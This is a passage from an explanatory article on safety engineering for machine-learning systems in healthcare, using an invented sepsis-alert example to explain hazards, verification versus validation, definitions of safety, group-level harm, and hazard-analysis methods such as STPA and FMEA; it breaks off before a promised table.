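# Safety engineering for AI in healthcare and other safety-critical sectors

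## What safety engineers do, and what changes when software learns from data

Safety engineering is the discipline of designing, building and running technical systems so that they do not harm people. It developed around railways, aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and now also covers medical devices such as ventilators and radiotherapy machines. Engineers call these systems safety-critical because their failure or misuse can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Where the discipline is mature, it works very well. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an American expert committee, cites a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights on commercial jets in 2022. At that rate, a person who took one flight every day would fly for about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

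Most of the methods behind that figure were developed for hardware and for software that programmers write line by line. For a machine-learning component, developers instead collect examples, and an algorithm derives the component's behaviour from them. Only some of the safety methods still work for such components.

### The basic vocabulary

| Term | Meaning | In a hospital | In aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
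| Harm | Injury to people, or damage to property or the environment | A patient dies of a drug overdose | Passengers die in a mid-air collision |
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions | An infusion pump delivers a drug ten times too fast | Two aircraft fly at the same height on converging paths |
| Risk | The likelihood of a harm combined with its severity | The yearly chance of a pump overdose, weighted by how badly it injures | The chance of a collision per flight, weighted by the deaths it would cause |
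| Verification | Checking that a system meets its specification | Engineers measure whether the pump's flow matches the rate on its display | Engineers feed simulated flight paths to collision-warning software and check that it warns at the specified distance |
| Validation | Checking that a system does what its users need in the setting where they use it | Nurses program the pump on a busy ward, and observers check that patients get the prescribed dose | Pilots meet the warning in a simulator, and observers check that they understand it and turn in time |

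The textbook chapter *Safety* describes a hazard as necessary but not sufficient for an accident. For example, a nurse may notice in time that a pump is running too fast, and aircraft on converging paths usually miss each other. Engineers concentrate on hazards because they can design against them, whereas luck often determines whether a hazard causes harm.

Verification and validation are easy to confuse, but a system can pass one and fail the other. A pump whose flow matches its display is still dangerous if the keypad leads tired nurses to enter 50 instead of 5.0.

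No system has zero risk, so engineers aim to bring risk below a tolerable level, which is the level a society accepts in a given context. Engineers usually define a safe system as one whose risk is below that level, though there are competing definitions.

### The V-model and the functional safety assessment

Engineers often draw the development of a safety-critical system as a V. Requirements and design run down the left side, implementation is at the bottom, and the checks run up the right side, each opposite the requirement or design it tests.

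For the infusion pump, engineers start at the top left of the V by writing down what patients and nurses need, including that the pump must never push a dangerous amount of air into a vein. One level down, they turn that need into a measurable system requirement: when a bubble above a stated size passes the sensor, the pump must stop within, say, one second. Below that, they divide the second among the parts, giving the software perhaps a fifth of a second to react. Programmers write the code at the bottom of the V, and testing then moves up the right side. Unit tests check the code against the component design, and integration tests check whether the sensor, software and motor work together. In system tests, engineers send real bubbles through a complete pump and time how long it takes to stop. At the top right, nurses use the pump in realistic conditions. This last step is validation, and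 the checks below it are verification.

The shape is meant to expose mistakes early. An engineer who has to write the bubble test alongside the bubble requirement soon finds out if the requirement is vague. The National Academies note that errors found late cost far more to fix than those found during requirements analysis.

Alongside the V runs a functional safety assessment, a systematic evaluation of how the system could fail and of what prevents each failure from hurting anyone. The National Academies set out its usual steps, which for the pump would go as follows:

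1. Hazard analysis: the engineers list the dangerous states, such as air in the line or an uncontrolled flow, and trace their causes.
2. Risk assessment: they estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and so which to tackle first.
3. Mitigation: they choose safeguards, for instance the bubble sensor and an automatic clamp.
4. Safety requirements specification: they write down what each safeguard must do and how to test it. The one-second rule belongs here.
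5. Design and development: they build the pump to meet those requirements.
6. Verification and validation: they show that the safeguards work, in the laboratory and in use.
7. Maintenance and monitoring: the manufacturer and the hospital watch for ageing sensors and other decline, and repair or update the pump.
8. Certification and documentation: they keep the evidence, including a record of every later change, and in some sectors a regulator must approve it.

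A general standard, IEC 61508, sets requirements for this work in electronic and programmable systems. Individual sectors have their own standards, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles and DO-178C for aircraft software. How strictly engineers must carry out each step depends on the assurance level, a grade that reflects how bad a failure could be.

Engineers link the hazard (air in a vein) to the requirement (stop within a second), the requirement to particular lines of code, and those lines to their tests. An inspector can start at any point and follow the links in both directions.

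### A sepsis alert

The next example, a system with a learned component, concerns sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own tissues and organs. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Sepsis* (2024) lists fever, confusion, a fast heart rate and difficulty breathing among the signs, all of which also occur in other conditions. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the international treatment guideline, estimates about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year.

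Delay matters because the infection keeps causing damage until treatment controls it, and the patient can develop septic shock, in which the circulation fails. The guideline recommends giving antibiotics ideally within one hour to patients with shock or probable sepsis, and within three hours to patients with possible sepsis but no shock if the concern persists.

The amount of harm caused by an hour's delay is much less certain than these deadlines suggest. Prescott and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. Most of it is observational, and two randomised trials found no link between earlier treatment and fewer deaths, though they mainly enrolled patients without shock and the differences in timing were small. *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*, an observational study, found that patients treated in the second hour had an 18% lower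 adjusted hazard of death than those who waited more than three hours, but patients treated in the first hour had only a 15% lower hazard. Perhaps doctors treat the sickest patients first, and the statistical adjustment does not fully remove the effect. The association between delay and death is most consistent in septic shock.

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients a year, of whom 500 have sepsis. The hospital and all its numbers are invented. A learned model scores each admission once and alerts the staff if the score passes a threshold. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis that it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis that it does not flag, is 90%.

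| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| No alert | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The alert detects sepsis in 400 of the 500 patients who have it (80%) and misses the other 100. It also fires for 10% of the 9,500 patients without sepsis, producing 950 false alerts. Of the 1,350 total alerts, 400 are correct, or about 30%.

This happens because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by nineteen to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false positives. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the rarer the condition, the larger the share of positive results that are false. Prescott and colleagues cite a comparison of scores on 221,429 ambulance records in which the best tool, NEWS2, had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 82%, yet only 6.5% of its positive results were correct. Those figures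 imply that fewer than 2 in 100 of the patients had sepsis.

Both kinds of error are hazards in the sense defined above. A doctor may recognise a missed case unaided, and a nurse may dismiss a false alert after a glance at the patient. Otherwise, a missed case can delay treatment, and a false alert can lead to needless antibiotics, which can cause side effects and contribute to drug resistance.

The invented alert is somewhat more accurate than a real one. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) studied a widely used commercial model from Epic in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of stays, close to the 5% in the invented example. When every score up to discharge was counted, the model had a sensitivity of 79%, but only 16% of its alerts were correct, which implies a specificity of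 roughly 79%.

Many of the correct alerts also came late. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered any test or treatment that suggested sepsis, sensitivity fell to 20% and the share of correct alerts to 5%, about the share expected from picking patients at random. The model would have passed verification against a specification of 79% sensitivity over the whole stay, but failed validation because it gave staff almost no early warning.

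### Training, generalisation and distribution shift

Where does such a score come from? Epic's model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of learned model, and the invented alert can be one too. It takes measurements x₁, x₂ and so on (heart rate, temperature, laboratory results), multiplies each by a numerical weight, adds them up and squeezes the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

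Developers gather data on past patients whose outcomes they know, and a training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights b. It adjusts them to reduce a loss function, which measures how wrong the model is on those patients. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. For a patient with sepsis, this adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave sepsis a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1. Deep neural networks, which process images or text, are trained on the same principle but have millions or billions of weights.

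A low loss on past patients is of little use in itself, since the hospital already knows what happened to them. What matters is generalisation, meaning performance on cases that played no part in training. Developers estimate it by holding back some of their data and testing on that. Mathematical guarantees exist too, but the National Academies point out that they rest on assumptions which practice violates. The main one is that new cases come from the same source as the old. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework for clinicians, warns that tests on held-out data from the same source almost always overstate real-world performance. (Clinical researchers call such tests "internal validation". In the engineers' vocabulary they are closer to verification.)

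Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. It can occur because the training data left out part of the operational domain (the conditions, users and population for which the system is designed and approved), or because developers trained the model on simulations. It can also occur when the mix of cases changes. For example, patients on whom the model always performed poorly may be rare in a university hospital but common in a rural one.

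The effects range from modest to severe. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008–2010. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, describes a model for detecting eye disease with a validated sensitivity of 87%. In public clinics in northern India, its sensitivity was 60–80% and its specificity was as low as 14%, partly because the clinics' cameras took poorer pictures.

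Shift can also be hard to tell apart from a real change in how ill patients are. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that the share of patients who set off Epic's alert each day rose from 9% to 21% as COVID-19 arrived, and the University of Michigan switched the alerts off. The mix of patients had changed, since hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The researchers did not measure whether the model had also become less accurate.

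### Which assumptions a learned component breaks

Conventional practice starts from a written specification. The pump has one, which states what should happen for every bubble, but the sepsis alert has no specification of the same kind. The National Academies observe that the specification of a learned component is in effect its set of training examples, which can never cover every possible input. The hospital can require "sensitivity of at least 80%", but that describes 500 patients taken together and does not determine whether the alert should fire for the feverish woman in bed 12. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this problem the specification bottleneck, because verification, testing and monitoring all need stated properties to check, and for learning systems those properties are scattered across regulations, procedures, incident reports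 and unspoken expectations.

Learning from data also breaks the chain from requirement to code. An inspector can point to the lines of the pump's code that stop the motor. A large neural network has no such lines, and engineers cannot find gaps in its training by reading its weights. A logistic regression is easier to read, but an inspector who sees that heart rate has a weight of 0.4 still cannot trace that number to a requirement. The weight is 0.4 because that value reduced the loss. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) presents a software framework that repairs part of the chain by linking each test result back to a requirement, though it does not restore the path through the code.

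Finally, software that learns from data is harder to check against rules. If the pump runs on for three seconds after a large bubble, it has a defect. If the alert misses a patient, that case alone does not show a defect, because an alert with 80% sensitivity is expected to miss one in five patients with sepsis. Whether a patient has sepsis can also be disputed, since no single test confirms it or rules it out. Engineers can prove that a small model follows some rules, for example that a fall in blood pressure never lowers the score, but this does not prove that the score is right. The National Academies report that formal proofs for large networks cover only narrow properties and do not scale, so verification has to rely on testing. The committee concludes that the V-model needs changes for learned components.

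*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that not all of this is inherent in machine learning. It blames a widespread abandonment of requirements engineering on the belief that machine learning is an entirely new kind of software. The argument has some merit, since a developer using logistic regression can still specify that an alert must arrive before treatment starts, and testing that requirement would have exposed the weakness that Kamran and colleagues found. *Unsafe at any AUC* also cautions against idealizing the older methods, because a component that meets its specification can still cause trouble through its interactions with other components, as was true long before software learned from data.

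## What it means for a learning system to be safe

Whether the sepsis alert is safe depends partly on what "safe" means, and engineers disagree about that. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), an account of discussions among researchers, found no single concise definition in use. Some participants meant that a system never enters a bad state, some meant that it withstands attackers, and others meant its effects on the people and communities that deal with it. Safety engineering has several more precise definitions, and the alert is safe under some of them but not others.

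### Risk below a tolerable level

The standard definition of safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". It comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, an international guide for people who draft standards. The National Academies adapted the definition in 2025. In Guide 51, the probability of a harm depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often a hazardous event then occurs, and how far anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

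The alert's sensitivity alone is therefore not enough for an engineer to determine its risk, as Guide 51 defines it, or to judge whether it is safe. Doctors will notice sepsis in some of the 100 patients the alert misses each year, and the harm to the others depends on how much the delay worsens their condition.

Someone also has to decide how much risk is tolerable, because data alone can't determine it. The National Academies point out that the tolerable level varies with context, so the same aircraft may have different limits in military and commercial service. The level also changes as a technology matures, and the Wright brothers accepted risks that airline passengers would refuse today. The limit should be strict enough to protect people but not so strict that it blocks useful inventions.

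Guide 51 advises writers to avoid the word "safe" where they can, because readers take it as a promise of no risk. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". For the same reason, a vendor would do better to state what the alert detects, and how often, than to call it safe.

### Why a low average loss is not safety

Machine learning has its own quantity called risk, and the shared name causes confusion. Suppose a model h turns a patient's measurements X into a prediction h(X), and Y is what actually happens to the patient. The model's risk is its expected loss:

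R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)] = ∫∫ L(h(x), y) f(x, y) dy dx

L is the loss on one patient, and f(x, y) describes how common each combination of measurements and outcome is. Nobody knows f, so developers average the loss over the m patients in the training data instead:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + L(h(x₂), y₂) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Training searches for a model that makes this second quantity small. If the training patients are independent draws from the population the model will serve, the two quantities converge as m grows. Varshney (2016) argues in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* that this method reduces risk but does not amount to safety.

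One reason is distribution shift. Another is that some kinds of patient are so rare that the data barely include them, even when the training patients come from the right population. For those patients, the score depends on the model's built-in assumptions. A logistic regression, for instance, assumes that each extra heartbeat per minute shifts the weighted sum by the same amount for every patient.

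The expected loss is also an average over an unlimited number of patients, but a small hospital sees few. If a hospital has 20 sepsis cases a year and its alert has a true sensitivity of 80%, the alert will miss four cases a year on average, but in about one year in thirty it will miss eight or more by chance alone.

A loss function can also give the same penalty to errors that do different amounts of harm. Logarithmic loss penalises a predicted sepsis probability of 0.1 for a patient who has sepsis as much as one of 0.9 for a patient who does not. The first error can kill the patient, while the second usually leads to an unnecessary check. The harm also depends on the patient's condition, since delayed treatment seems to matter most in septic shock. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) therefore allows the loss to depend on the patient's measurements as well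 as on the prediction and the outcome.

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, has the same weakness. The alert classifies 8,950 of the 10,000 patients correctly, or 89.5%. A model that never raised an alert would classify 9,500 correctly, or 95%, but would miss all 500 patients it was meant to find. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues, 2024) explains that accuracy does not separate misses from false alarms, so a model can score well by always choosing the majority class.

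Suppose instead that a miss counts k times as much as a false alert. The alert's errors then add up to 100k + 950, and the silent model's add up to 500k, so the alert is better whenever k is above 950/400, or about 2.4. Most doctors would probably choose a much larger k, but that choice is a judgement about patients that training cannot supply.

High accuracy can also fall far short of what safety engineers expect. A National Academies committee notes that a 5% error rate is considered excellent on ImageNet, an image recognition test, whereas critical subsystems in conventional engineering can need failure rates below one in a billion. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a misread image does not necessarily cause a failure. Still, the committee considers the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

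Averages also hide small groups. Suppose that 50 of the 500 sepsis patients belong to a group for whom the alert works badly:

| | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |
| Everyone else | 450 | 84% | 378 | 72 |
| Total | 500 | 80% (79.6% before rounding) | 398 | 102 |

Overall sensitivity is still 80%, but the small group has 10% of the cases and 29% of the misses. A sepsis patient in the small group is 3.75 times as likely to go undetected as one in the large group. A developer trying to raise overall sensitivity has little reason to fix this, because raising sensitivity by one percentage point in the large group finds as many extra patients as raising it by nine points in the small one.

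Varshney and Alemzadeh propose that the risk of harm in a protected group should be at most 5/4 of the risk in the rest of the population. If the harm is a missed case of sepsis, the alert fails this test by a wide margin. The comparison has to be per patient. The formula they print adds up the harm in each group without dividing by the group's size, so taken literally it would compare 30 misses with 72, and the alert would pass. Guide 51 also calls for an estimate of the risk to each affected group of users, so a hospital that reports only the overall 80% has not properly applied even the standard definition.

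### Uncertainty as part of safety

The 40% in that table is an assumed figure. A real hospital would have to estimate it, and 20 detections among 50 cases would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 54%. If the hospital tested the alert on only 100 sepsis patients, about ten would come from the small group, and the estimate would be nearly useless.

In *Analysing Safety*, Möller (2005) argues that the definition of safety should account for gaps of this kind. Many writers treat safety as the inverse of risk, but Möller objects that this leaves out how much anyone knows about the risk. In practice, every evaluation of risk is an estimate, and two systems with the same estimated risk are not equally safe if one estimate is little better than a guess.

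*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) describes a ship that, by its engineers' calculations, is almost certain not to sink. A further calculation shows that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer would fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculations may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. The argument relies on decision theory's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, as at a roulette table, and uncertainty, where they are not.

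Varshney brought this idea into machine learning by defining safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge or data, so more of either could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains however much data we collect. Suppose two sepsis alerts each detect 80% of cases in testing, one on 5,000 cases from twenty hospitals and the other on 50 cases from one hospital. The best estimate of risk is the same for both, but the first is safer by Varshney's definition because its estimate is less uncertain.

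Some decision theorists would reply that probability can express every kind of uncertainty. They would describe the second alert with a wider spread of possible sensitivities and keep the definition unchanged. That works only if the decision-maker looks at the spread. Someone who compares only expected harm is averaging over the spread, so the two alerts can look equal again. It seems better to name the uncertainty separately, as Varshney's definition does, but that definition doesn't say how far to reduce risk and uncertainty, or how much narrower an interval must be for a hospital to accept one more expected miss.

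Epistemic uncertainty is also hard to measure. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that existing methods have key limitations, and that conformal prediction, a popular family of methods, mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty. The model's own confidence is no substitute because, as Vonderhaar and colleagues warn, a model can be confident and wrong about a kind of case missing from its training data.

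### Harm without a fault

All 100 of the alert's misses could happen even if every server were running and every line of code were correct. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, does not cover this kind of harm because it addresses hazards caused by malfunctions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) identifies the standard's underlying assumption that a vehicle will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

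A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". In these cases, either the specification has a gap or the technology cannot do what the situation demands. An insufficiency causes harm when a particular circumstance, called the triggering condition, exposes it.

A fatal crash in Florida in 2016 fits this description. A Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the highway. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes the official investigation, which found that the car's automation was neither designed nor able to identify a crossing truck. The investigators also criticised a design that let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. ISO 21448 also covers that problem, under foreseeable misuse.

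The standard was written for road vehicles, but its categories also apply in hospitals. A patient may score too low because heart medicine keeps their pulse slow, which is a performance limitation with an identifiable trigger. Requiring 80% sensitivity over the whole stay is an insufficient specification, because a model can meet it with alerts that fire after treatment has begun, as many of the Epic model's alerts did.

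This definition suits learned components well because a miss counts as a safety problem even if no one finds a defect, and because it directs engineers towards the conditions that produce misses. However, Koopman and Widen doubt that developers can find enough of those conditions before release. There may be a very large number of dangerous situations, each very rare, in which case many will first appear in use.

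### Safety as a property of the whole system

*System safety engineering* (2014) quotes the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". In Leveson's account, accidents often come from unintended interactions among components and can happen even when no part has failed. Safety is an emergent property of the way technology, people and organisations work together, so the sepsis alert on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. Engineers maintain safety by enforcing constraints on all three.

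Dobbe applies this view to AI and sets out four conditions for controlling any process. On the ward, they would look like this:

- There must be a goal, such as starting antibiotics within an hour for probable sepsis.
- Someone must be able to act, so the alert has to reach a person who can order the drugs.
- Someone must be able to observe the patient's state, so laboratory results have to arrive while they are still current.
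- The people and software in control need an adequate model of the process. A nurse, for example, should know that only about 30% of alerts are correct and that silence is not an all-clear.

If a nurse dismisses several false alerts in a row and then ignores a correct one, the patient waits longer for treatment, even though the alert's sensitivity is still 80%.

Safety therefore also differs from reliability, which is the probability that a component will meet its specification for a given time. Following Leveson, Dobbe calls high reliability neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An alert that runs for years without interruption is of little use if it always fires after the doctors have acted. An alert that crashes every week may be acceptable if the screen plainly shows the fault and nurses check patients by hand until it recovers.

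Safety also differs from security. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), engineers judge safety against the risk that society tolerates, and security against a policy that the system's owner writes. Suppose the hospital's policy allows only two engineers to change the alert's threshold, and nobody else can. The alert is secure by that policy, but it may still miss 60% of the sepsis cases in the small group. Poor security can also cause harm, since an intruder who raised the threshold would make the alert miss more cases. Leveson (2019) therefore includes intentional losses under safety.

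The systems view is demanding because Leveson defines safety as the absence of losses, including damage to reputation as well as deaths. Taken literally, this definition would make every working hospital unsafe. The system's boundary is also unclear, since the alert depends on the pharmacy, the laboratory and the staffing budget. Dobbe advises drawing the boundary around the conditions that designers can at least partly control, and assigning responsibility for the others to institutions.

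### When total harm falls but some people are worse off

Makers of autonomous vehicles often promise a "positive risk balance", meaning that their cars will cause less harm overall than human drivers do. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, regard this as necessary but insufficient. In their example, a technology halves road deaths but the remaining victims are all children getting on or off school buses, an outcome few people would accept.

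Koopman and Widen also draw on 74 incidents, reported by San Francisco's fire department, in which robotaxis interfered with its work. In some cases, a car was blocking the way because it had stopped to avoid a crash. Nobody definitively showed that these incidents had injured anyone, and a count of crashes would leave them out.

Robotaxi safety is difficult to compare with that of human drivers. Americans drive about 74 million miles for each road death, and when Koopman and Widen were writing, robotaxi companies claimed perhaps one to three million miles each, too few to compare death rates reliably. A new robotaxi may also have a good record because of its automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, even if its software drives slightly less safely than a human would in the same car.

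Koopman and Widen therefore propose a new definition, under which a system is acceptably safe if it meets a set of safety constraints. Low total risk will usually be one of them. Others might limit the harm done to a particular group or require the car to obey traffic law.

The sepsis alert can produce the same conflict. Suppose staff recognised 60% of cases in time in both groups before the alert was introduced, and rely on it entirely afterwards. Late or missed cases fall from 200 a year to 102 overall, but rise from 20 to 30 in the small group. The alert is a success if judged by net risk, but Koopman and Widen would call it a transfer of risk and would not accept it as it stands.

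The hospital could limit group harm and still keep the alert, which now gets help in time to 98 more patients a year, if staff also continued their old checks. A constraint on group harm gives the hospital a reason to look for such a solution. If the only alternative were to block the alert, the loss of that help would be a strong objection to the constraint. A harder problem is that people disagree about which constraints to impose, and each added constraint makes it more likely that a system that saves lives will fail one of them.

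Outcome data are still necessary. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, describe rigorous studies of past performance as "one key component" in building scientific consensus on safety. This view is compatible with Koopman and Widen's position.

### Which harms count

Guide 51's definition of harm includes damage to property and the environment, whereas ISO 26262's is limited to injury to people. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a much wider scope for AI safety as a research field, covering any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Its list of harms includes bias, misinformation, loss of privacy and economic damage.

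Their argument is largely practical. A field's boundaries influence which research gets priority and which experts politicians listen to, so a narrow definition can leave serious harms neglected. They reject limiting AI safety to catastrophes from future systems. They also reject treating it as just a branch of safety engineering, because much useful work on preventing harm uses no engineering methods. Their definition still has limits. For instance, they treat justice for people whom AI has already harmed as mainly a separate goal.

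Dobbe discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud and algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income. Families fell into debt and lost their homes, and some people killed themselves. Dobbe argues that designers should have treated a false accusation as a hazard and analysed its effects on a family, which would have led to safeguards such as a proper means of appeal.

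The argument for a narrower scope is that designers can't reasonably answer for every harm. Hansson uses bridges as an example. Engineers are responsible if a bridge collapses, but people also jump from bridges, drop objects on passing boats and commit crimes underneath. Designers can often solve such problems more easily than anyone who comes later, which favours giving them wide responsibility, but they can't foresee every use and misuse.

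Varshney counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold. A badly chosen news story falls below it, while a wrong diagnosis or prison sentence can be well above. The threshold keeps attention on serious matters, but it can hide patterns in smaller ones. If most of the alert's 950 false alarms fell on one ethnic group, each needless blood test would be too minor to count as a harm, even though the pattern would matter. Koopman and Widen include such patterns in their definition of risk.

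The dispute over how to define safety matters less for the sepsis alert than for harms without physical injury, such as a leak of patient records. The 30 misses in the small group are both unequal treatment and a threat to health, so even the narrowest definition covers them, provided that someone breaks the figures down by group. Harms without physical injury can also be serious, and the wide definition is right to include them. But an engineer who can estimate how many patients will get antibiotics late has no comparable method for estimating the harm of lost privacy, even if it is classed as a safety problem.

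### What engineers have to measure

A test on past patients provides only some of the necessary evidence. The rest has to come from the wards.

| If safety means | For the sepsis alert, engineers have to measure |
|---|---|
| Risk below a tolerable level | How many patients get late treatment or needless antibiotics, how badly this harms them, and whether the risk to each group is below a limit that someone set beforehand |
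| Low risk and low epistemic uncertainty | The same harms with confidence intervals, plus the share of new patients who resemble few or none of the training cases |
| No unreasonable risk from the intended function | Which conditions cause errors when nothing has broken, how common those conditions are, and how fast testing still uncovers new ones |
| A property of the whole system | The time from first signs to antibiotics, how often staff act on alerts or dismiss them, and what happens to patients while the alert is out of service |
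| Meeting a set of constraints | Total harm against a fair baseline of care without the alert, the change in harm for each group, and any harm to other patients whom nurses leave in order to answer false alerts |

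## Finding out what can go wrong

Engineers can only measure harms they have thought of, so hazard analysis comes before testing. Its main methods differ in where analysts start. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they start from the losses they want to prevent and study who controls what. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), they consider how each part or step of a system could fail. With a fault tree, they trace one bad outcome back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they follow a flow of material or information and apply fixed prompts such as "more" or "late" to it.

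### STPA on the sepsis alert

Nancy Leveson developed STPA from the systems view of safety. It has four steps.

First, the analysts name the losses that the hospital wants to prevent. For the sepsis alert, these might be that a patient dies or suffers lasting injury because treatment came late, that a patient suffers side effects from antibiotics they did not need, or that another patient is harmed while nurses are answering false alerts. The analysts then name the hazards that could lead to these losses, such as a patient with probable sepsis going more than an hour without antibiotics.

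Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who can act on whom and what information comes back:

- The model receives heart rate, temperature and laboratory results, and can send an alert to the nurse.
- The nurse sees the alert and the patient, and can call the doctor, take more measurements and give drugs.
- The doctor hears from the nurse and reads the results, and can order tests and antibiotics.
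- The patient's condition changes with treatment, and later measurements show the change to the staff.

The model, the nurse and the doctor each act on a picture of the patient that may be wrong or out of date.

Third, the analysts take each control action and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| Control action | Not given | Given wrongly | Wrong timing | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
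| Model alerts nurse | A patient has sepsis and no alert appears | An alert appears for a patient without sepsis | The alert appears after the doctor has begun treatment | The alert disappears before the nurse reads it |
| Nurse calls doctor | The nurse dismisses a correct alert | The nurse calls about the wrong patient | The nurse finishes the drug round first and calls two hours later | The nurse ends the call before mentioning the low blood pressure |
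| Doctor orders antibiotics | The doctor takes the absence of an alert as an all-clear | The doctor orders them for a patient with a viral infection | The doctor waits four hours for a laboratory result | The doctor stops the course too soon, or continues it after tests rule out infection |

Fourth, they work out why each unsafe action might happen, and these explanations are called loss scenarios. A nurse might dismiss a correct alert because the hospital gets nearly four alerts a day and about 70% of them are false. A doctor might rely too much on the absence of an alert. Suppose the doctor would put the chance of sepsis at 40% before knowing whether there was an alert. If the alert's usual error rates hold for such patients, the lack of one should lower that estimate only to about 13%, which is still far too high to ignore.

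Another scenario comes from the design, and a more accurate model would not prevent it. The model scores each admission once, so a patient who develops sepsis on the third day has already had their only score.

The analysts turn each scenario into a safety constraint. For the single score, the constraint could be that the hospital must reassess every patient for sepsis at least once per shift. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues point out in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* that such constraints leave the solution open. The hospital could run the model again, which would produce more false alerts, or nurses could check patients by hand, which would take time. For the dismissed alerts, the constraint could be that a nurse must measure blood pressure and breathing rate before closing an alert.

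Leveson and her co-author John Thomas claim that STPA takes less time than older methods and finds more causes of accidents. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports this claim but warns that the number of items can grow exponentially. Even the three actions in the table produced twelve unsafe ones, each of which can have several scenarios.

### What analysts have found with STPA

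Jatho and colleagues used STPA to study the scores that American doctors and pharmacists use to judge whether a patient may misuse prescription drugs. Machine learning produces these scores in 27 of the 51 jurisdictions they checked (the states and the District of Columbia). The programmes that provide the scores are meant to reduce addiction and overdose deaths, but the team found that the scores are designed to predict drug diversion, which is the illegal distribution or abuse of prescribed drugs. A score could predict diversion perfectly without reducing addiction or overdose deaths, so testing its accuracy would not have exposed the problem.

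Jatho and colleagues go further and suggest that the scores could increase deaths. They cite a rise in overdose deaths while diversion and opioid prescribing fell, but this does not establish a cause. They also had no access to a real scoring system and worked from manuals, legal documents and published research.

A closer parallel to the sepsis alert is a system that helps doctors diagnose disease from images. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) identifies four losses, five hazards, 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios for such a system. The hazards include relying too heavily on the system and rejecting its advice out of distrust. A designer who tries to prevent only over-reliance could easily make doctors more likely to reject the system's advice.

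They used the results to design a screen that shows doctors how much different explanations of a diagnosis agree, but they have not yet tested it with doctors. Their analysis left out data quality and faults in the algorithm, both of which can also injure patients.

### FMEA on the training pipeline

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) suits a device such as an infusion pump, whose motor, clamp and bubble sensor are separate parts. Engineers can ask how each part might fail, what could cause the failure, what its effects would be and how anyone would notice. A large neural network is harder to divide into parts, because what it has learned about one symptom may be spread over many weights.

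Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, therefore analyse the process that produces the model. They work at the self-driving vehicle company Torc Robotics and the testing firm TÜV Rheinland. Their pipeline has eleven steps: requesting, collecting, ingesting, validating and preprocessing data; training, tuning and analysing the model; and deploying it, validating it and analysing feedback. (A hospital would want to validate the model before any nurse acts on an alert, so it would have to change this order.) For each step, their template lists typical failures and remedies. Applied to the sepsis alert, some rows might look like this:

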